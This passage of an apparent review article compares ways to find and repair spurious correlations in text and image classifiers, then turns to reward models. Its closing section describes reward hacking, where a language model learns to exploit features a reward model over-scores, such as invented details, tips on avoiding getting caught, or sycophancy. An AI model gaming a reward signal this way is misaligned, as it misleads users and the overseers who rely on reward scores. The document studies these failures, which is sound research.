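$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{main}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\text{aux}}(y \mid b(x))$$

where $b(x)$ lists the predicates that are true of $x$. Suppose the auxiliary model gives "contradiction" 80% and the other two labels 10% each whenever there is a negative word. If the main model has learned nothing yet, the loss is $-\ln 0.8$, or about 0.22, for a pair that is a contradiction and $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.3, for one that isn't. The exceptions produce ten times as much loss, so the main model has little reason to learn the rule about negative words and much reason to learn what the exceptions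 have in common. At test time it works alone.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested the repaired MNLI models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs made to expose reliance on shared words. For example, "the judge thanked the actor" doesn't entail "the actor thanked the judge", although both use the same words. Half of the pairs in HANS are entailments, so guessing would score 50%. For CivilComments, they report accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. The results below are for BERT, averaged over three runs.

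| Repair | HANS | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | No improvement | 71.8% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 66.0% |
| Product of experts with extra weight for rare groups | 65.0% | 64.7% |

The best repair for one task is among the worst for the other. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that retraining the last layer fails on MNLI because the patterns are spread across three labels in a way that a frozen network can't undo. This seems plausible, because a last layer can give less weight to a simple feature such as an identity word, but if BERT's earlier layers haven't learned to recognise when two sentences use the same words in different roles, retraining the last layer can't add that ability.

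The 12.6-point gain on HANS is large compared with the standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs, and the MNLI score fell by at most 1.2 points. But the repaired BERT is still wrong on about a third of the HANS pairs. An unrepaired RoBERTa scored 74.5%, and the same repair raised that to 78.6%. Switching to a better model therefore did more than repairing the weaker one. Switching wouldn't have helped on CivilComments, where RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy before repair was 55.7%, about three points below BERT's.

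A better score on HANS also does not mean that the model has become robust in general. On ANLI, a set of pairs written to fool models, BERT trained with a product of experts got only 23% to 30% right, less than the third expected from guessing.

### Whether automatic groups match hand-made ones

On CivilComments, last-layer retraining with UNMASK's groups reached 71.8% for BERT and 72.1% for RoBERTa. Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 70.1% with groups based on human annotation. Ravuru and Srivastava rightly describe this as a match. The 1.7-point difference for BERT isn't evidence that the automatic groups are better, because the standard deviation was 1.9 points over three runs and the 70.1% comes from another paper's experiments. The result is still useful because nobody had to mark which comments mention which identity.

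The test of reliance added little to this repair. The BERT result uses the nine features that passed the strictest version of the test. With all ten features from the statistical search, BERT reached 70.7%, a difference well within the noise. RoBERTa showed no consistent benefit from dropping features. Including one unneeded feature among ten may do little harm. The test would matter more if the search returned many features that the model doesn't rely on.

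Simpler ways of finding features also achieved much of the gain. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the same repair but replaced UNMASK's features, in turn, with the ten words most strongly linked to a label, a list of single words that had passed UNMASK's statistical tests, and a language model's untested suggestions. The words that had passed the tests gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.2%. The other two alternatives each gave about 65%, with large differences between runs.

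The tested words provided about 70% of the improvement over ordinary training (9.2 of 12.9 points). The untested words, which were all insults, also helped. This is probably partly because cutting the groups to equal size also makes toxic and harmless comments equally common, which would help with toxic comments whatever the groups were. Retraining on data balanced only by label would show how much of the gain this explains.

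With a product of experts, the insult list instead did better than UNMASK's features, reaching a worst-group accuracy of 69.3% compared with 66.0%. With UNMASK's features, the classifier flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more abuse, which Ravuru and Srivastava attribute to a stronger suppression of the link between identity and toxicity. If they are right, the repair weakened this link as intended but went too far, and the better list of features made it go further.

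### Choosing a repair

The choice of repair depends first on how many real examples break the association. If there are many and they are labelled, retraining the last layer on balanced groups takes little compute, introduces no editing artifacts, and has the best results on Waterbirds in the comparison above. Plumb and colleagues left such methods out of their experiments because earlier studies had found them less effective than augmentation. The later results on last-layer retraining make that exclusion harder to justify.

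Reweighting works less well when exceptions are very rare. With 30 photographs in Just Main for every 2,970 in Both, each of the 30 would have to count 99 times as much to balance the two splits, and a network could memorise them. Editing or generating images is then the better choice, and it is the only one of these repairs that can work if every example fits the association. When object outlines are available, editing is the better option, because the editor knows exactly what has changed. Without outlines, generated images can show new scenes, but someone should check a sample, since neither ASPIRE nor SAGE verifies that each image shows what it should.

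If the exceptions exist but nobody has labelled them, the choice between predicates and clusters depends on whether a short rule can describe the feature. Predicates suit words, lengths and overlap in text. Clusters suit backgrounds and other features that dominate how an image looks, but would probably miss a small object in a corner.

Which layers to retrain depends on whether the network already has the right feature. Retraining the last layer is quick, so it makes sense to try that first and retrain the whole network if accuracy on the exceptions doesn't improve. For text, new examples should reverse the label in many different ways. Counting negative words and shared words before and after augmentation would show whether the new text has strengthened an old association.

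Testing a repair requires group labels, even if the repair itself does not. SAGE and UNMASK both built their groups automatically, but labelled test sets were still needed to show that the repairs had worked. A few hundred labelled exceptions are enough for a rough test, and also for choosing settings if a separate portion is kept for that.

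## Dataset search compared with explanation methods

All of these repairs require someone to have already found the spurious association. Searching the dataset is one way to find it, but Plumb and colleagues describe explanation methods, such as saliency maps, as the most common way for image models. Some of these methods need no annotations, so in principle they could reveal a feature that nobody had thought to annotate. Much of the evidence on whether they do so in practice comes from two 2022 studies of small image classifiers, which seem to reach opposite conclusions.

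### Saliency maps, concept scores and influential examples

The simplest kind of saliency map scores each pixel of an image by the size of the gradient of the class score $F$,

$$M(x) = |\nabla_x F(x)|$$

which measures how much the score would move if each pixel changed very slightly. The user looks at the brightest regions, one image at a time, and guesses what the model is using.

Slightly changing some pixels can affect a classifier's score very differently from hiding a whole object. Suppose the score for "racket" is $r + \min(p, 1)$, where $r$ is the evidence from the racket and $p$ is the evidence from a person. In a photograph with $p = 3$, small changes to the person don't affect the score, so the gradient at the person's pixels is zero and the person appears dark in the gradient map. But hiding the person would reduce $p$ to 0 and lower the score by 1.

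Integrated Gradients, a later method, deals with this case by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. As $p$ rises from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that. The person's score is therefore 3 × 1/3 = 1, which matches the effect of hiding them. Two other common variants are SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, and Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network.

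TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors, scores a concept instead of pixels. To test for hospital tags, the user collects images with tags and trains a linear classifier to separate them from other images, using the numbers $h$ in one of the network's hidden layers. The classifier's weights $\theta_c$ give a direction for the concept, and

$$\nabla_h F(x) \cdot \theta_c$$

is positive if moving the image's representation in that direction raises the class score. SPIRE-R finds its "person" direction in much the same way. TCAV tests only the concepts that the user provides.

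Influence functions look at the training data. For a test image $x_t$, they estimate how its loss $\ell$ would change if a training image $x_i$ counted slightly more:

$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the most influential training images for a tagged X-ray all have tags too, the model may be using the tag.

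### A misleading map

Plumb and colleagues object that saliency maps require the user to study each map, infer what it means, and then decide whether the inferences form a consistent pattern. They also give an example of a wrong inference, in which the saliency map for a photograph of a tennis player could easily suggest that the classifier doesn't rely on the person to detect the racket. But when they removed the person, the classifier no longer detected the racket, and when they removed the racket instead, it still detected one.

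One photograph is enough to show that a map can mislead, but not how often this happens. To support the broader claim, Plumb and colleagues cite other researchers' doubts about these methods, but they don't report a trial of their own in which people used maps to search for patterns.

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* uses the flip rate as its explanation. It criticizes only local explanations, which each describe a single image. A statement like "The prediction changes 63% of the time if we hide the people" describes the model's behavior on thousands of images, and nobody has to interpret a picture to understand it.

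### Planting signals in the training data

Researchers can check whether an explanation is right only if they know what the model uses, so Adebayo and colleagues planted signals in their training data. They used X-rays of hands in five age groups, X-rays of knees with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment, they added a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a background blur to a single class. The tag, for example, went on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They trained a small six-layer network and a ResNet-50, five times for each condition.

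They confirmed that a model had learned the signal with what they call the spurious score:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\left(f(x^{+c}) = j \;\middle|\; f(x) \neq j\right)$$

Here $j$ is the class that had the signal in training, and $x^{+c}$ is the image $x$ with the signal added. The score is the share of images whose predicted class switches to $j$ when the signal is added. Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if the score is above 0.85, and normal if it is below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

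The spurious score is a counterfactual test much like SPIRE's, except that it adds the feature instead of hiding it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore judged the explanations against the kind of test that Plumb and colleagues recommend as the alternative to explanations. Adebayo's team could run the test because they knew which signal to add, but someone who didn't know would first need a list of candidate signals.

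They then compared explanations from the spurious and normal models using three measures:

- The known-signal measure compares a spurious model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- The unknown-signal measure compares the two models' maps of images without the signal. A high value is bad, because a user would see nothing unusual about the spurious model.
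- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of images with the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal model would seem to rely on the signal too. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

They measured the similarity between saliency maps with SSIM, an index of how alike two images look. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays. "Other maps" covers plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which gave similar results.

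| Measure | Tag, other maps | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, other maps | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 | – | – |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it and the image contained it, but none reliably highlighted the blur. The evidence on blur is weaker than it looks in the table, because an appendix to the paper gives values between 0.49 and 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on the same X-rays.

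The false alarms are the most damaging result, because they make a bright tag in the map poor evidence that the model relies on the tag. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient map's similarity to the ideal map was 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. For the other three methods, the score was only 0.02 to 0.07 higher when the model relied on the tag.

One possible reason is that a tag's sharp edges stand out in a map whatever the model does. *RoentMod* (2025), which edits chest X-rays to look for shortcuts, cites studies where saliency maps barely changed after researchers randomised the network's weights, so such maps reflect the image more than the model.

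A cleaner way to measure false alarms is to add a feature only after training, so that the model can't have learned to use it. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) adds a bright pixel to the corner of test images, or the word "peach" to test sentences, and checks whether the explanations mark it as important. A pixel that was absent from training may still affect the model's output, but comparing outputs with and without the pixel would reveal that.

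### How much the unknown-signal results prove

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that saliency maps don't reveal a signal the user doesn't know about. Their results clearly support this only for Guided Backpropagation. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39 for the tag, which is weak similarity by their rule of thumb, so the spurious model's maps looked different from the normal model's. It is hard to tell whether the tag caused that difference without knowing how much the maps of two normal models differ.

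The conclusion may still be right for a simpler reason. A user who wants to check a model usually has only that model, so they have no normal maps for comparison. An odd-looking map of an untagged hand also wouldn't suggest hospital tags.

However, the measure assumes that the user sees only images without the signal. An engineer who checked maps of held-out X-rays from the same source would keep seeing tagged ones. The known-signal result would be the relevant one, and the maps would highlight the tag. But they would also highlight it fairly often for a model that doesn't use it, so the engineer would still need to paste the tag onto other X-rays to test whether the model relies on it.

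TCAV did better in that the spurious model's scores differed significantly from the normal model's when the list of concepts included the tag or the stripes. It failed to detect the blur even when the researchers tested for it. When the list contained only parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist, they found no significant difference between the models for any of the signals. Finding no difference with six concepts is weak evidence that the scores are the same, but there is also no obvious reason why scores for the wrist should reveal a tag.

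Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms. Their results table seems to conflict with this, because it reports no significant difference between the normal and spurious models on the false-alarm measure, which by their definition would count against TCAV.

Some methods don't require the user to name concepts in advance. One of them, ACE, cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of their examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur. ACE could therefore suggest a tag to a user who hadn't thought of one, but not reliably.

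Influence functions picked up all three signals, including the blur, in the sense that images with the signal became more common among the top-ranked training images. But this happened only for test images that contained the signal, so the user would have to choose such an image and then notice what the top-ranked training images had in common, which would be easy to miss if it was a blurred background.

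A standard quality check for these rankings counts how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image. The spurious models scored higher on this check, so a user who relied on it would have more confidence in the worse model. We would expect the higher scores if a tagged test image retrieves tagged training images, since those all belong to one class.

### A study with 200 people

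Similarity scores don't measure what a person would conclude from an explanation, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study. They showed 200 people explanations from dog-breed classifiers and asked how likely they would be to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. In a control condition, participants saw the model's predictions without an explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

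| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were both warned and shown TCAV scores rejected the spurious model, giving it a median rating of 2. Without a warning, the median rating was a neutral 3.

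Among people who received no warning, all three explanations lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these changes as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model's median stayed at 4, so people rated the better model higher. Influence functions lowered both models' ratings equally, which suggests general doubt more than detection of the problem.

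TCAV's success among people with a warning is also uncertain. They rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one, the same difference as without a warning. The warning may have made them stricter with both models without helping them tell the two apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. People who had a warning but no explanation rated the spurious model higher than the normal one.

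Half of the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, and only 51 were researchers or practitioners in the field. Professionals working on their own models might do better, particularly on images they know well. For example, a radiologist might be quicker to question a model's reliance on a hospital tag than a member of the public would be to spot a problem with a photograph of a beagle.

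*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a larger study in which 1,150 people saw a few of a classifier's predictions, with or without saliency maps, and then had to predict its output on new images. One scenario was telling huskies from wolves, where a classifier can rely on the background. People shown uninformative maps predicted the classifier's output less accurately than people shown no maps.

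### Whether the information is in the explanations

People may miss a spurious signal because the explanation contains no trace of it, or because they can't see the trace. To separate these possibilities, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the person with a trained classifier, which predicts from a single explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would score 0.5.

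The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds of model, the expected loss of the classifier, in bits, is

$$1 - D_{JS} + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\right]$$

where $D_{JS}$ measures how much the explanations from the two kinds of model differ, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one. If the explanations don't differ at all, even a perfect classifier has a loss of one bit, the same as for guessing a coin toss. In practice, the classifiers weren't good enough for their loss to be a reliable estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy.

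They used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three artifacts: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each artifact, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each, using new images. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients, the influential examples from TracInCP, and the concepts from Concept Model Extraction.

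| Collection | Artifact | Heatmaps | Influential examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.707 |
| dSprites | Noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.744 |
| 3dshapes | Square | 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.595 |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 0.996 | 0.867 | 0.720 |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 0.987 | 0.703 | 0.569 |

Every score is above 0.5 by more than the margin of error, which is at most 0.04. So explanations contain information about whether a model relies on an artifact, even when the artifact is noise, which has no particular location. No method is best in general. Influential examples did best on dSprites, while heatmaps did far better than the others on 3dshapes.

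Cardozo and colleagues also show that the earlier similarity scores can be misleading. For a toy task, they made artificial heatmaps that were ideal, noisy or completely random. The random ones still scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, compared with 1.000 for the ideal ones. Their own score fell from 0.823 for the ideal heatmaps to 0.512 for the random ones. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the problem presumably depends on the kind of image and the amount of noise. Even so, a value such as 0.65 can't be interpreted without a baseline.

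This work refutes the idea that explanations contain no trace of an unknown signal. It doesn't challenge the user study, and Cardozo and colleagues agree that people often can't see that trace. It also doesn't provide a practical detector, despite the paper's claim about unknown signals. Their classifier learned from labelled explanations of 140 models, 70 with the artifact it was later tested on and 70 without it, so anyone training it this way would already need to know what to look for. A fairer test would train the classifier on squares and stripes and then see whether it could detect noise.

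It is also unclear what the classifier detects. For an image from an unaffected class without the artifact, an ideal heatmap would look the same for both kinds of model. The classifier scored 0.49 on the artificial heatmaps for such images, no better than guessing, but between 0.98 and 1.00 on the real heatmaps from 3dshapes. It must therefore be using some side effect of training on altered data rather than a highlighted square or stripe. This may be useful as a warning that something is wrong, but the user still wouldn't know what to repair.

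### Combining attributions with a second dataset

Explanation methods show what seems to matter to a model, but not whether it should. Comparing datasets helps with that by showing which associations fail to carry over from one dataset to another, although it doesn't show whether the model uses them. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches for text classifiers based on BERT.

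First, they score each word by the attention the model pays to it when making its prediction, averaged over a dataset. Rare words can get high scores by accident, so they subtract a penalty:

$$\hat{I}_t = \log I_t - \frac{\lambda}{\log(1 + c_t)}$$

where $I_t$ is the average score of word $t$ and $c_t$ is how often it occurs. With $\lambda = 6$, one of the values they tried, the penalty is about 8.7 for a word that occurs once and 0.9 for one that occurs a thousand times.

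Second, they apply the same model to another dataset for the same task and look for words that matter much more on the first than on the second. "Great" should matter in reviews of films and restaurants alike, while "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews. This step also picks up legitimate words that are specific to one subject, such as "delicious". In the third step, they therefore replace each remaining word with near-synonyms and measure how much the model's accuracy changes. If replacing "bread" with "loaf" changes the predicted sentiment, the model was probably relying on that particular word.

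Crowd workers then judged the 50 highest-ranked words after each step. The table gives the share that they considered spurious.

| Reviews | Attention scores alone | After comparing datasets | After replacing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

On film reviews, the attention scores alone returned almost only legitimate words, which is expected because a good sentiment model should pay attention to words like "terrific". Someone reading the list would therefore have to look hard for a spurious word. Most of the improvement on films and restaurants came from replacing words, which is a counterfactual test. Using Integrated Gradients instead of attention made little difference, with 34% for films and 60% for restaurants, so the later steps seem to matter more than the choice of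 explanation.

These percentages don't measure how strongly the model relied on the words. The workers judged whether a word determines the sentiment, so they would count any neutral word as spurious. The final lists include "staff" and "tastes". When Wang and colleagues trained a new model with the spurious words hidden, it correctly classified only 0.24% of the kitchen reviews containing such words that the original model had misclassified. The words may have had little influence, or the new model may have found other cues.

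A second experiment is more convincing because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. The task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in a dataset whose makers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians so that gender would predict occupation. Of the 12 gendered words on an existing list, such as "she" and "mrs.", six were among the method's top ten words and nine were among its top 50. The association was so strong that a simple word count would probably have found them too.

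The comparison needs a second dataset that doesn't have the same spurious association. If both datasets came from crowdworkers who wrote "not" whenever they needed a contradiction, negation would matter equally in both and look legitimate. The method also examines only single words, so it can't find associations based on length or overlap. Its advantage over UNMASK is that it starts from the model's behavior, so it can find a word the model relies on even if that word isn't associated with the label in the dataset.

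### Explanations summarised over a whole dataset

Since 2025, several researchers have tried to fix the main weakness Plumb and colleagues identified in saliency maps, which is that each map describes only one image. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into named segments, such as rock or water, and averages the importance of each segment over the dataset. In a set of photographs of actions like climbing and fishing, where the surroundings tend to reveal the action, segments such as rock, water and sea generally had less influence on the predictions of a less biased model. The method produces a short ranked list, much like SPIRE's, but its entries still depend on the accuracy of the saliency maps.

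*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides every image into the same blocks instead of using named segments. It ranks the blocks by importance for each of three models and compares the rankings with a statistical test over the whole dataset. This works better for shortcuts in a fixed position, such as a tag that is always in the same corner, than for those that can appear anywhere, such as a person. It also requires other models for comparison.

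An older technique, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), clusters similar saliency maps so that a person can look at a few clusters instead of thousands of maps. Delzer and Bender used it to sort images into groups for repair and found that it struggled with complex features and with very small groups, which are the most important ones to identify for repair.

In their study, repairs based on explanation methods generally worked better than the others. The most consistently effective was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which searches for small edits that change the model's prediction and adds the edited images to the training data. It is both an explanation method and a form of augmentation, so it is closely related to SPIRE. But the study compared ways of repairing models, and it doesn't show whether dataset search or explanation methods are better at finding an unknown association.

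Other methods combine dataset search and explanation by design. Spuriosity Rankings and WASP, for example, search a dataset using a network's own units or weights. *CB-SLICE* (2026) looks for groups of errors in concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of named concepts and then predict the label from those concepts alone. It describes each group with concepts and recovered the known problem groups in datasets such as Waterbirds better than earlier methods. It works only on this type of model, so it can't check an ordinary classifier after training.

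Bolaños and colleagues do something similar for sound. They collect the moments in each recording that an explanation marks as important, look for concepts that recur across many recordings of a class, and have a person judge them. In one case, the model was using laughter to predict applause. They tested the method on datasets with and without spurious associations, and report that it reliably found the ones the models had learned.

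The best recent figures on detection and false alarms come from *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), which studies classifiers that use an image and a text together. Its method estimates how much the image and the text each contribute to a prediction, and flags predictions that depend unusually heavily on one. In tests on handwritten digits and chest X-rays with planted shortcuts, it flagged every case where the shortcut was in the image and 73.8% of those where it was in the text, with no false alarms. A looser threshold raised detection of text shortcuts to 81.0% but produced false-alarm rates of 4.4% on digits and 6.7% on X-rays.

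The paper also compared counterfactual edits with other explanation methods. The edits separated shortcut cases from normal ones about as well as InterSHAP did, with an AUC of 0.987 on digits and 1.000 on X-rays, compared with 0.985 and 1.000 for InterSHAP. They were much better at showing where in the image the shortcut was. The overlap between the region they identified and the true one was 0.97 on digits and 0.84 on X-rays, which was 0.41 and 0.69 higher than for the best of the other methods. These results are for shortcuts that the researchers planted, and they may not carry over to subtler ones.

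### Comparing the approaches

The table compares searching a dataset and then editing inputs, as SPIRE and UNMASK do, with the three standard kinds of explanation. Several entries depend on experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, so those entries apply mainly to small image classifiers.

| | Dataset search with edited inputs | Saliency maps | TCAV | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features nobody suspected | Only if the annotations or a language model's proposals include them | Possible, if the user sees an affected image and recognises the problem | Only if the user happens to test the concept | Possible, if the user picks an affected image |
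| Features that are hard to see | Yes, if someone can label and edit them | Poor for blur | Missed the blur even when tested | Blur affected the ranking, but people may not notice |
| False alarms | Can come from the marks of editing | Common | Unclear | Unclear |
| Human effort | Judging a short list (29 pairs for COCO) | Studying maps one at a time | Collecting images for every concept | Studying the top-ranked images for each test image |
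| Data needed | Object outlines, or texts and a language model | The model and some images | The model and a few hundred images per concept | The model and its training data |

No one appears to have published a trial comparing the two approaches. In such a trial, one group of people would use dataset search and another would use saliency maps to examine the same models, some flawed and some sound. Researchers would then count the real problems and false alarms each group reported. Researchers have run human evaluations of each approach separately. For example, *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) reports a human evaluation of slice discovery, the search for groups of images on which a model does badly.

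The result of a direct comparison would probably depend on which feature was planted. SPIRE would do well with an association between rackets and people, because COCO's annotators outlined both. It would miss the hospital tag if nobody had annotated tags, whereas a saliency map of the first tagged X-ray might show it. Neither method would be likely to find the blur unless someone thought to look for it.

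Like explanation methods, dataset search can therefore miss unknown features, in its case because they aren't on the list of candidates. This is the fairest criticism of it, but people can inspect and extend the list. Someone who sees a tag highlighted in a few maps can add it to the candidates and then paste it onto 100 X-rays that don't have one. If only a handful of the predictions change, the maps were probably misleading. If most of them switch to the same class, the model relies on the tag, even if the maps of other images don't highlight it.

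## Spurious associations in language models and reward models

Chatbots raise the same questions as classifiers, with the added problem that one model's error can become another model's goal. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred. They then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. Under the usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that people prefer response $R_1$ to $R_2$ is

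$$P(R_1 \succ R_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. If the preferred responses in the training data tend to be longer, the reward model can fit the data better by giving length itself a higher score.

A classifier that looks for people to find rackets doesn't change the photographs it receives. A language model in training does change what the reward model receives, because it shifts towards whatever scores well, and researchers call the result reward hacking. In one common set-up, the language model maximises its average score minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far it has moved from its original behaviour. The best solution gives each response $y$ the probability

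$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability before this training. If a feature adds $b$ to the score and has no other connection with it, the odds of that feature grow by a factor of $e^{b/\beta}$. With $b = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 148, so a feature that was in 1% of responses would end up in about 60%. Real training usually stops short of this solution, but a small bias in the reward can clearly have a large effect.

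### Associations in a preference benchmark

Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK's search and statistical tests on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. They searched each of its six subsets separately, with "preferred" and "rejected" as the labels.

| Subset | Features that passed | Example | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.39 |
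| Safety | 61 | Refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information | preferred | 161 |
| Math | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown section headers | preferred | 2.83 |
| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | rejected | 2.00 |
| Precise_IF | 0 of 95 | – | – | – |

They didn't test a reward model, so they found these associations only in the data. Their description of the results as recovering known biases of reward models goes too far. Reward models are known to score long responses too highly, but in Focus and Ties the long responses are more often the rejected ones. By their figures, people rejected 82% of the Focus responses with more than 300 words, which implies that people rejected about 42% of the shorter ones. A reward model with the known bias would do badly on Focus.

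The odds ratio of 161 also may not indicate a spurious association. It applies to apologetic words, such as "sorry", in response to a prompt about personal information, while apologetic words alone have an odds ratio of 25.5. Refusing such a prompt is often right, so the combined feature may be part of what the label means, as "excellent" is in a film review. Its precision is 100% after rounding. With no exceptions at all, the plain odds ratio would be infinite, so 161 must reflect either a few exceptions or a correction for an empty cell.

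Markdown headers look more like a superficial cue. People preferred 47% of the Factuality responses with headers, compared with about 24% of those without. But the language model that wrote the more accurate responses could also have used headers more often. The same could be true of the opening phrase in Math, so the phrase doesn't establish Ravuru and Srivastava's suggestion that the benchmark rewards a teacherly tone over correctness.

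### Searching for biases in a reward model

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, test Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on RewardBench2 when they wrote. Their search starts from the model's behaviour. They write prompts on 20 topics with the help of a language model, collect responses from several open models, and score them with the reward model. Another language model is given the responses and scores, and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring responses. Its instructions don't mention reward model biases, so that it doesn't just list known ones from its training data.

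To test a feature $A$, language models make two minimal rewrites of each response, one with the feature and one without. The reward model's bias is the average difference in score,

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, also compares the two versions, and $J(A)$ is the share of pairs in which it prefers the version with the feature. Wang and colleagues call the feature a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, so that the reward model favours it and the judge doesn't.

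The search then repeats. It keeps the features with the best combinations of high $R$ and low $J$, uses a language model to generate variations, and tests those. The last round uses three rewriting models from different companies, since a side effect of one model's style is unlikely to appear with all three. A feature must pass t-tests on both measures after a Bonferroni correction. Wang and colleagues then remove duplicates and harmless features by hand and test the rest on new prompts.

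Of the 17 features that reached this final test, 10 were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest was triple spacing between words in answers to questions about politics. The search found it by chance, after a typing error in one sampled response led the language model to propose spelling mistakes, then repeated words, then extra spaces. The reward model penalised the first two, but the extra spaces raised the score.

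Other findings are more worrying. When users asked for help with unethical behaviour, the reward model favoured responses that described the mistakes that get people caught. When users asked about events that never happened, it favoured responses that quoted a named official. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader feature, invented details about the event. These raised the score by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a 93% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. The judge preferred the responses with invented details in only 15.6% of pairs.

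Some of the ten may not be biases. One is suggesting that a user distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, and another is including a short checklist for reporting unethical behaviour to the police. Claude preferred responses without these features, but many people would disagree.

The results also depend on the topic. Lists changed the score by only 0.02 across a broad mix of prompts, but raised it by 2.30 for requests for how-to guides. An average over all prompts would have hidden this preference, though a list may well be the right format for a how-to guide.

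To check what the search misses, Wang and colleagues added artificial biases to a reward model's scores. In the first step, the language model could propose the right feature even when the added bias was small compared with random noise, which suggests that its proposals are partly guesses based on general knowledge about responses. It did best when only some responses had the feature, and it can't propose a feature that none of the sampled responses contain. The estimates are rough because each comes from ten trials.

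Wang and colleagues don't propose a fix for these biases, and they tested only one family of reward models. They also caution that a language model may never learn some of the biases. For example, it may not learn triple spacing, because a tiny probability multiplied by 148 is still tiny.

### Adding preference pairs to the training data

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) starts from a fixed list of five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. It tests four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same preference dataset.

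Their editing method addresses a problem in most of the text experiments above. If GPT-4o has rewritten only one of two responses, the reward model may respond to GPT-4o's style. They therefore have GPT-4o rewrite a response to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compare the two rewrites. For each feature, they made 100 pairs and asked three people to choose the better response in each.

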